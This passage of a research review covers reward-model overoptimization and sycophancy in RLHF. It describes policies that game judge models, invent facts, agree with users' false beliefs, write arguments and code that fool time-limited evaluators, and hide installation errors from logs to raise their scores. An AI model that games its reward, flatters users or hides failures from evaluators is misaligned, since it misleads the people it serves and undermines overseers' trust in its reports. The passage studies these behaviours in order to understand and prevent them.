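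Their explanation is that a finite set of comparisons leaves most answers unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at first, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The best fit gives the first two answers equal scores. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each of them 0.5% and the third answer 99%. The third answer appears in no comparison, so the loss doesn't penalize making it more likely.

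One experiment used a toy problem with a small network, a tree of possible sequences and a single recorded preference. All three methods tested moved a good deal of probability onto sequences that were not in the data. With DPO, the amount varied considerably between runs.

### Does the gold reward always fall?

Optimizing against an imperfect reward model does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that choose among a model's answers without retraining it. Under these methods, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Recent experiments have produced more than one of these patterns.

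In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a judge model that scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. On medical questions unlike the training questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models read two stories and output which was better, and the policy trained on these judgments with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs. They trained the gold model, which had 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. They measured quality with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number.

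One of their 4-billion-parameter reward models wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policy trained against it peaked at a gold rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the same model before it had any reward-model training was at 542 at that step. The trained reward model therefore gave a much better policy at the peak but a slightly worse one at the end. They also found that enlarging the reward model kept helping even when it was already bigger than the policy, at least for reward models that gave a verdict without reasoning first.

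In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a milder outcome when they trained small Qwen and Llama policies with reinforcement learning and an ordinary KL penalty. They used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. But the gold reward mostly levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

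They credit the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger fall than runs with stronger ones. That fits the finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping, because the policy stops near the top of the curve, before the decline.

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that a policy exploits its own reward model's particular errors. The Qwen and Llama reward models each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but they made different errors. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident specifics, and the Llama model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither checked facts. Wang, Du and colleagues then asked the trained policies about 300 invented studies, laws, towns and the like. The policies trained against the Qwen reward model made up details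 in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% before training. The policies trained against the Llama reward model made up details much less often, but two kinds of policy left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before.

Optimizing against a reward model may barely raise the true reward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small single-author preprint, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward was an existing model's confidence that an answer was correct, given without access to the right answer. Correctness against the known answers served as the gold reward. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, no average gain in accuracy on held-out problems exceeded four percentage points. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the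 judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training that policy directly on correct answers brought no clear gain either, so part of the failure lies in the short training recipe. The larger policy improved by about five points when trained on correct answers.

Wang also tested whether judges fail because the policy becomes more capable than they are. Policies fooled better judges less often, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between a judge's AUC and how often the policy eventually fooled it. The gap in ability between policy and judge had no clear effect, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. These results tentatively agree with Gao and colleagues that the quality of the reward signal matters more than the size of the policy.

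### How much can more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one, starting from a simplified model. Imagine a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. Someone compares M pairs of answers, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The policy sees the results and the prompt, and it may move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

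σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. The K term comes from the number of nats needed to move an average. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ upwards by m takes m²/(2σ²) nats, so a limit of K nats allows a shift of at most σ√(2K).

The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives only the average value in expectation. At best, it picks the highest-value answer among the roughly 2pM known answers relevant to the prompt, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N).

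The data limit is highest when p = 1, meaning every comparison is relevant to every prompt. With M = 300,000 comparisons, the limit is then √(2 × log 600,001) = √26.61, or 5.16σ. With 3 million, it is √(2 × log 6,000,001) = √31.21, or 5.59σ. Ten times as much data raises the limit by about 8%.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL budget beyond which only data helps | Best-of-n sample size for that budget |
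|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats | about 16,000 |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 11.0 nats | about 160,000 |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 nats | about 1.6 million |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59σ | 15.6 nats | about 16 million |

The bound is nearly the best possible. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, some choice of comparisons lets a policy get within a factor of about √2 of it. Their construction compares every pair in a fixed set of answers, so 300,000 comparisons can completely rank 774 answers. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one adds risk without any gain.

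Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model (Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward) as the gold reward model and the source of every label. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. Besides best-of-n, they tested exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers by the ideal factor exp(r/β), as a substitute for reinforcement learning.

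For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Across the ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, the square root of log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

This is good evidence that the returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better than the square root when the labels for the smallest proxy were noisy, though the square root was clearly ahead for the larger proxies. Each fit also has two free constants, so it tests the shape of the growth but not the size of the ceiling.

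The ceiling does not match the experiment if p = 1. Picking the best of 8,192 answers takes about 8 nats, and at 8 nats the formula allows no further gain beyond about 1,500 comparisons. But the measured peak kept rising up to 300,000. This could be because p is far below 1, meaning that comparisons on one prompt teach a reward model only a little about another, or because the reward models extract much less from the data than the bound allows. The way the dataset grew points towards a low p, since each prompt always contributed 300 comparisons and the smallest dataset, with 600, covered only two prompts.

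The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is only approximate. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of all 8,192 answers to four prompts and found that all four distributions leaned to the low side. They list other reward distributions, human preferences and actual policy training as open questions.

### Why a well-calibrated score would level off

In this theory, more optimization either helps or makes no difference, which seems at odds with the falling curves in the experiments. The discrepancy comes from the kind of reward model the theory uses.

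In Aouad and colleagues' construction, each answer's score is its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons collected. If a policy chooses answers using only the comparisons and the prompt, the expected gold reward of whichever answer it chooses is that answer's score. The policy's average gold reward therefore equals its average proxy reward, so a larger KL budget can only help. Because the data limit how high the gold reward can go, gold reward rises and then flattens as the budget grows.

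This argument doesn't require rewards to be normally distributed. It also shows that the gold reward falls only if the reward model gives some answers higher scores than the evidence supports and optimization reaches those answers. If there is no information about an answer, its posterior mean is the average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward it. A neural network fitted to comparisons has no such safeguard and may give a strange answer a very high score, as the small reward model did with the tornado.

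In the earlier worked example, multiplying every score by 0.8 converts it to a posterior mean. The same answer still scores highest, because all the scores are equally uncertain. If the reward models in the experiments were much less certain about unusual answers than about ordinary ones, the correction would change which answer is chosen, because it would pull the unusual answers' scores further towards the average.

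Computing a posterior mean requires a correct account of how rewards vary and how evaluators choose, which nobody has for real language models. The result is most useful as a standard of comparison. Gold reward falls because the reward model's scores don't reflect where they are uncertain, and limited data does not make the fall inevitable.

### When the labeller is also the truth

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. use the gold model both to supply the labels and to grade the results. Wang, Du et al. and Raychev et al. also train their proxies on labels from the gold model. The labels therefore cannot be wrong, which removes one of the two parts of the residual error.

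Gao and colleagues state this as the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a labeller who picks an option that only appears to match what the labeller wants, as when a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Adding noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, does not reproduce this kind of error, because more data removes the effect of the noise.

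Rafailov and colleagues come closer, since their labels were human choices and GPT-4 did the grading. But GPT-4 would still count a mistake it shares with people as quality. Mistakes that only people make would lower the win rate, but nothing would distinguish them from other causes of the decline.

The riddle about the sponge shows how much depends on the gold model, which scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. Choosing the pothole therefore counted as an improvement in the experiment. The same would happen with errors that match a user's beliefs. If the gold model favoured answers that repeat a user's wrong date, the gold reward would rise as a policy learned to repeat wrong dates, however many comparisons the reward model had and however carefully its scores reflected them.

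## What changes when the errors follow what the evaluator believes?

Errors that follow the evaluator's beliefs share one feature, unlike scattered mistakes. The small reward model that overrated a sentence about potholes made a mistake about one riddle, and a policy that exploits that mistake gains nothing on other prompts. A reward model that overrates agreement makes the same mistake on every prompt where the user is wrong.

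Suppose a reward model's errors shift the reward tilt (the mean score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones) up or down at random from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of one point. Across 10,000 prompts, the shifts average out to within about 0.01 points of zero. If evaluators also give agreement a bonus worth 0.1 points, the bonus still averages 0.1 however many prompts there are. Training adjusts one set of weights on all the prompts, so the random shifts largely cancel while the bonus always pushes toward agreement. The policy can learn to agree with stated beliefs in general, including on topics that never came up in training.

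Language models may already tend to defer to claims in the prompt before any preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable source's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that deference to users and deference to other sources rise and fall together and depend on overlapping weights. Optimization would then only have to strengthen a general tendency to defer.

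A policy can also learn a general habit of agreeing from prompts where agreement is right. Suppose users' beliefs are true on 80% of prompts, and agreeing scores one point higher than disagreeing on those prompts and one point lower on the rest. A policy that cannot tell true beliefs from false ones gains 0.6 points on average by agreeing, so it learns to agree with false beliefs too, even though the reward model scores every prompt correctly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for preference data with many valid claims in *From Preference Data to Personalization*.

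### What optimization does to agreement

The theorems of Shapira and colleagues treat each prompt separately, so they don't depend on a general habit. They start from the ideal solution of the standard objective, which reweights the base policy's answers by their scores. They write the weight as exp(βr) instead of exp(r/β), so a larger β means more optimization pressure. Let Z be the average of this weight over the base policy's answers, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not. The optimized policy's rate of agreement is the base-policy average of A × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own rate leaves

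agreement after − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's answers. On a prompt with a false belief, optimization therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(βr). The identity is exact for the ideal policy and holds for any bounded feature of an answer, not only agreement.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the result also has a simpler form. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting answers. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

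Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, and answers that agree score one point higher than answers that correct it. Then m₁/m₀ is exp(β). The odds of agreeing start at 1 to 9, and at β = 2 they become 7.39 to 9, so the policy agrees 45% of the time.

| β | Agreement with the false belief | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
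| 2 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 4 | 86% | 1.58 nats |

The last row requires about as much divergence as picking the best of 12 answers, which is light pressure compared with the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached. Scores can also vary within each group. If they vary in the same way in both groups, the variation multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor, so it increases the divergence without changing the agreement rates.

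### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-n

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β × p₁ × p₀ × reward tilt

where p₁ and p₀ are the base policy's probabilities of agreeing and correcting. So under weak pressure the sign of the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues prove the matching result for a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, sycophancy rises for every β up to some limit. In the example the approximation predicts 28% at β = 2, well short of the true 45%, because the growth speeds up as agreeing answers become more common.

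Under strong optimisation pressure, a few extreme scores can reverse the shift toward agreement. In their counterexample, every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers score 0 except for a rare few that score very high. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, but at large β the rare high scores dominate m₀ and the policy favours correcting answers.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 1% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0. If 10% of answers agree before optimization, agreement falls to about 4% near β = 1.3, then climbs to 77% at β = 4. A developer who tested this reward model only under light pressure would conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

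A version of the theorem also holds for best-of-n sampling. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. If there are no ties, the change in agreement is n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹). When n is large, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the highest-ranked answers, so the change depends on which kind of answer fills the top ranks.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-n picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the n draws agrees. In the example, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for n = 10, even if the gap in scores is only a hundredth of a point. With a gap that small, reinforcement learning at β = 4 would raise agreement only from 10% to 10.4%.

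### From votes to reward tilt

These results take the scores as given. To trace the tilt back to the labels, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds that an evaluator prefers the agreeing answer, taken over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy.

If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the bias statistic equals the reward tilt. When 73% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, the log-odds are 1 and the tilt is one point, as in the example. A 55% majority gives a tilt of only 0.2, but the effect depends on β times the tilt, so agreement reaches the same 45% at β = 10.

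The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model of unlimited capacity, so the tilt is not an estimation error. More data only makes the reward model learn it more reliably. With 100 comparisons of mixed pairs, the estimate of a 0.2 tilt has a standard error of about 0.2, so noise could hide it. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.02, and the reward model will almost certainly learn the tilt, which improves its accuracy against the labels.

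The bias is a preference for whatever view the user has expressed. Evaluators can favour responses that agree with the user whether the user calls a policy a success or a failure, so balancing the data across opinions does not remove the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that bias from shared working conditions may be correlated across evaluators, in which case quality control based on their agreement would not remove it either. Taking a majority vote can even increase the tilt. If three evaluators each independently prefer the agreeing answer with probability 73%, the majority picks it 82% of the time, and a reward model trained on the majority votes would learn a tilt of 1.5 instead of 1.

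Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative tilt. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, perhaps because it is too servile. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.1. Under Bradley–Terry, a near-certain loss implies a very large gap in quality, so a few such losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

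Real choices need not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and inconsistent preferences in which the bias statistic is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. They also prove that if every choice probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, the tilt is at least the bias statistic minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a positive tilt is guaranteed when the bias statistic is above about 0.22, which corresponds to a majority of about 56%.

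### Measured tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured reward tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, which pairs each question with a hint of what the user believes. In some prompts the user offers a guess ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt they sampled 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate.

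Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and the larger ones had no clear advantage.

To test the theory's main prediction, they divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-n with a separate policy. Sycophancy rose with n on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt prompts. The same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers, so the test mainly shows that the sign of the tilt carries over from deliberately written answers to answers that another policy produces naturally. The test used no human labels and can't show that biased evaluators caused the tilt. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training, but this comparison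 covers only one pair of models.

Whether a 30 to 40% share of positive-tilt prompts raises overall sycophancy depends on how often the base policy already agrees. Suppose agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. A policy that starts at 10% agreement on every prompt drops to 9.5% at β = 0.5, then rises to 17% at β = 2 and 30% at β = 4. A policy that starts at 50% falls to 39% at β = 2. If the policy can respond to each prompt separately, very strong optimization moves sycophancy toward roughly the share of positive-tilt prompts, which is 35% in both cases. The policy ends up agreeing on those prompts and correcting the user on the rest.

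The 30 to 40% figure is also an uncertain measure of false-belief prompts. In one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and in one published example the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. Agreeing is not a factual error in either case.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style is another problem. Their two instructions may produce answers that differ in confidence, warmth or length as well as agreement, and they didn't control for length or the intensity of sentiment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which reward models scored otherwise identical answers higher when they stated higher confidence, and another study in which reward models could score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Some of the tilt may therefore be a preference for confidence. A policy would still become more sycophantic if its agreeing answers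 were more confident, but not because of evaluators' attitude to agreement.

### When agreement does not grow

Errors that follow the user's belief can still produce a negative tilt. Suppose a correction is truly worth two points more than an agreeing answer, and evaluators give agreement a bonus of 1.5. The error follows the user's belief on every such prompt, but the tilt is −0.5, so optimization makes the policy correct users more often, though more slowly than it would with unbiased labels. Sycophancy grows under weak pressure only if the bonus exceeds the value that evaluators place on being right.

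The argument also weakens when the base policy almost never agrees with the false belief, because the change in agreement is proportional to p₁ × p₀, which is then nearly zero. With a one-point tilt and β = 4, a policy that starts at 10% agreement ends at 86%, but one that starts at 0.1% ends at about 5%. The second policy would still agree more than half the time at β = 7, so a low base rate mainly increases the optimization pressure needed.

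A model can know a fact and still have a substantial probability of agreeing with a user who denies it, and that probability is the base rate in the formula. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* measured how firmly a model held an answer by how strongly it favored that answer over the alternative before anyone questioned it. When a user's objection named a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

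At the other extreme, a policy that already agrees almost every time has little room to get worse. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, sided with users' stated opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. Even a strong positive tilt could have added only about eight percentage points. The study also found a sign of tilt in the data. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones along a direction in the model's internal activations associated with sycophancy.

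Actual training may also fall short of the ideal policy that the theorems describe. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

### Why would evaluators prefer agreement?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have this preference because they find a correction rude or because they share the user's mistake. Both reasons are present in the Berlin Wall example. The researchers conjecture that if shared mistakes are important, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when someone else does. They did not test this. Their evidence that the preference exists comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an earlier analysis of human preference data.

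Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence on the conjecture, though they didn't set out to test it. They used a language model to grade how much the answers in three datasets of human comparisons validated the user's claim, then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
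|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the requests were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.36, roughly a third of the tilt in the worked example. But these overall figures include valid claims, which it is usually right to agree with.

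The last column fits the conjecture, because Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, has by far the largest preference for agreeing with invalid claims. But the datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, and the overall gap is largest in HH-RLHF. In a proper test, the people who wrote the prompts and a separate group would judge the same prompts and answers.

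### Other tests of the sign prediction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied the evaluator directly to test whether a judge model's grading instructions could make a policy sycophantic. They chose 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour agreement. For each value, one rubric rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. One rubric for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against each rubric.

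After 1,000 steps, for each of the 20 values, the policy trained to favour that value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The gap grew with optimization, as the theory predicts, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500. But it was small compared with the 38% rate under a neutral judge, and the values had been picked to produce an effect. For 20 values chosen at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

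Preference data in which nobody judged the answers had a much larger effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with 11 different challenges. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

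In half of the DPO data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback. When Blank and colleagues trained on this kind of data alone, the policy gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

In the theory, labels that always favour the large model imply a reward equal to the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the large model and its probability under the small one. This reward favours giving in to the user, and reversing the labels reverses its sign. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models from the same family, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained policy's rate. This supports the prediction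 that the sign of the tilt determines the direction of change, but the tilt came from which model wrote the answers, not from what any evaluator believed.

The result also bears on whether a policy can learn to agree as a general habit. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search of those found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a data-attribution method barely reduced the effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. They attribute the change to the difference between the two models that wrote the answers, and argue against Shapira and colleagues' explanation that the model learns a general rule that agreement is good.

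## Has this been seen in models trained on human feedback?

Experiments with a gold reward model cannot reveal errors that evaluators share. Finding those errors requires human judgements and a separate standard of correctness to check them against. It also requires a reward that mostly works, because the claim being tested is that optimization finds the errors that remain in a good reward. A policy trained on a reward that can't tell good answers from bad ones will go wrong, but that shows only that someone chose a bad reward.

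### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct if it passed all of that problem's tests (34 on average).

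The reading task used two reward models, a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so its reward was designed to imitate the evaluators instead. In a pilot study, people checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

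Wen and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which model wrote them. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

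| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which cites the result as strong evidence that RLHF can produce persuasive but wrong answers, reports a 1.8-point drop for the general reward model. Approval minus correctness equals the share of answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected, and the error rate is the sum of those two shares. Solving for both in that setting shows that wrongly accepted answers rose by 9.3 points, which accounts for almost all of the 9.4-point rise in approval.

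Evaluator carelessness doesn't explain the result. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's work than on the earlier model's, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten evaluators, the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one option, while the earlier model sometimes drifted to the other. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

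Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. The optimizer was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

### What the reward model could not see

The reading result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the study's code and found that both reading reward models scored arguments about a story during PPO without receiving its text. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the story. When they asked GPT-4o, it judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough to answer the questions.

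A policy in that position has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran the original training and found that each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the experiment for the general reward model with the full story, a newer base model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, and the proxy reward also rose. In the original set-up, accuracy was roughly 52% before training and 50% after.

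They also tried the new set-up with the story withheld again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the policy learned so little. But accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, even though the flaws were back. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have mattered, which undercuts the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

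The critics reran one of the three settings and used no human evaluators, so they have not shown how people would judge the corrected model's wrong answers. They found milder problems in the programming task. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

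In that version, the original team also replies that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because a person with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended. But the original paper doesn't mention withholding the passage, and it presents its set-up as standard practice.

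The reading experiments therefore used a badly chosen reward. Without the story, a reward model can judge little beyond how the argument sounds, so these experiments can't show what happens to the last few errors of an accurate reward model. The programming experiment is better evidence. Its reward matched human verdicts about as well as another person would, and the policy learned to pass tests written by evaluators who weren't involved in training. An error that a reward shares with people can therefore carry over to new people. But the designers chose to reward only two easy tests, and they measured people's judgements only before and after training, so the experiment can't show the errors growing as optimization pressure increases.

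### Training on what the evaluator believes

The withheld story is an example of a broader problem, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically. Let s be everything that happened while a model carried out a task, and let o be the part that the evaluator sees. The true value of s is G(s). The evaluator has the right values but incomplete information, so they form a belief about what probably happened given o, and score the episode by its average value under that belief:

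G_obs(s) = average of G over the evaluator's belief given o

If evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these scores, and o depends only on s, then a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. The remaining error, G_obs − G, comes entirely from the labels. The same result applies to DPO.

Suppose an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. To the evaluator, an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error message is worth −4, and one whose error the assistant has hidden is worth −6. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a hidden failure, an empty log scores −2 on average. Hiding the error therefore raises the score from −4 to −2 while lowering the true value from −4 to −6. Hiding raises the score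 as long as the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below two thirds. In simulations of a similar example, Lang and colleagues found that the trained policy switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where their theory predicted.

Their main theorem applies whenever the policy that RLHF favours differs from the truly best one. Call a policy's average G_obs its apparent value and its average G its true value. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its apparent value exceeds its true value by a wider margin. That margin equals the evaluator's average overestimate of the policy minus their average underestimate. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the favoured policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

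Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An assistant overjustifies if it fills the log with detail the evaluator doesn't want, because a quiet log would make the evaluator suspect it had done nothing. "Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically produces false beliefs, with or without an intention to deceive.

The proof assumes nothing about how people form beliefs, so the same accounting would work for any proxy reward. It gives the direction of the error but not its size. The model also gives a reason why optimization makes the error worse. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved would give correct feedback on average. Once an assistant hides every failure, this evaluator would treat an empty log as a failure and score it −6, but a reward model fitted to earlier judgements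 would still score it −2.

Designers who knew the evaluators' beliefs exactly could sometimes infer the true values from their feedback. In the installation example, though, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparisons can't show that the evaluator values the two differently. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four toy cases in which ordinary RLHF went wrong. It found the best policy in three, one of which they attributed to luck.

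This is the clearest case of optimization exploiting residual error, since the evaluators' values are right and the reward model fits their choices perfectly. But the theory and its simulations show only that the mechanism is possible, not how much of it a real training run would produce.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

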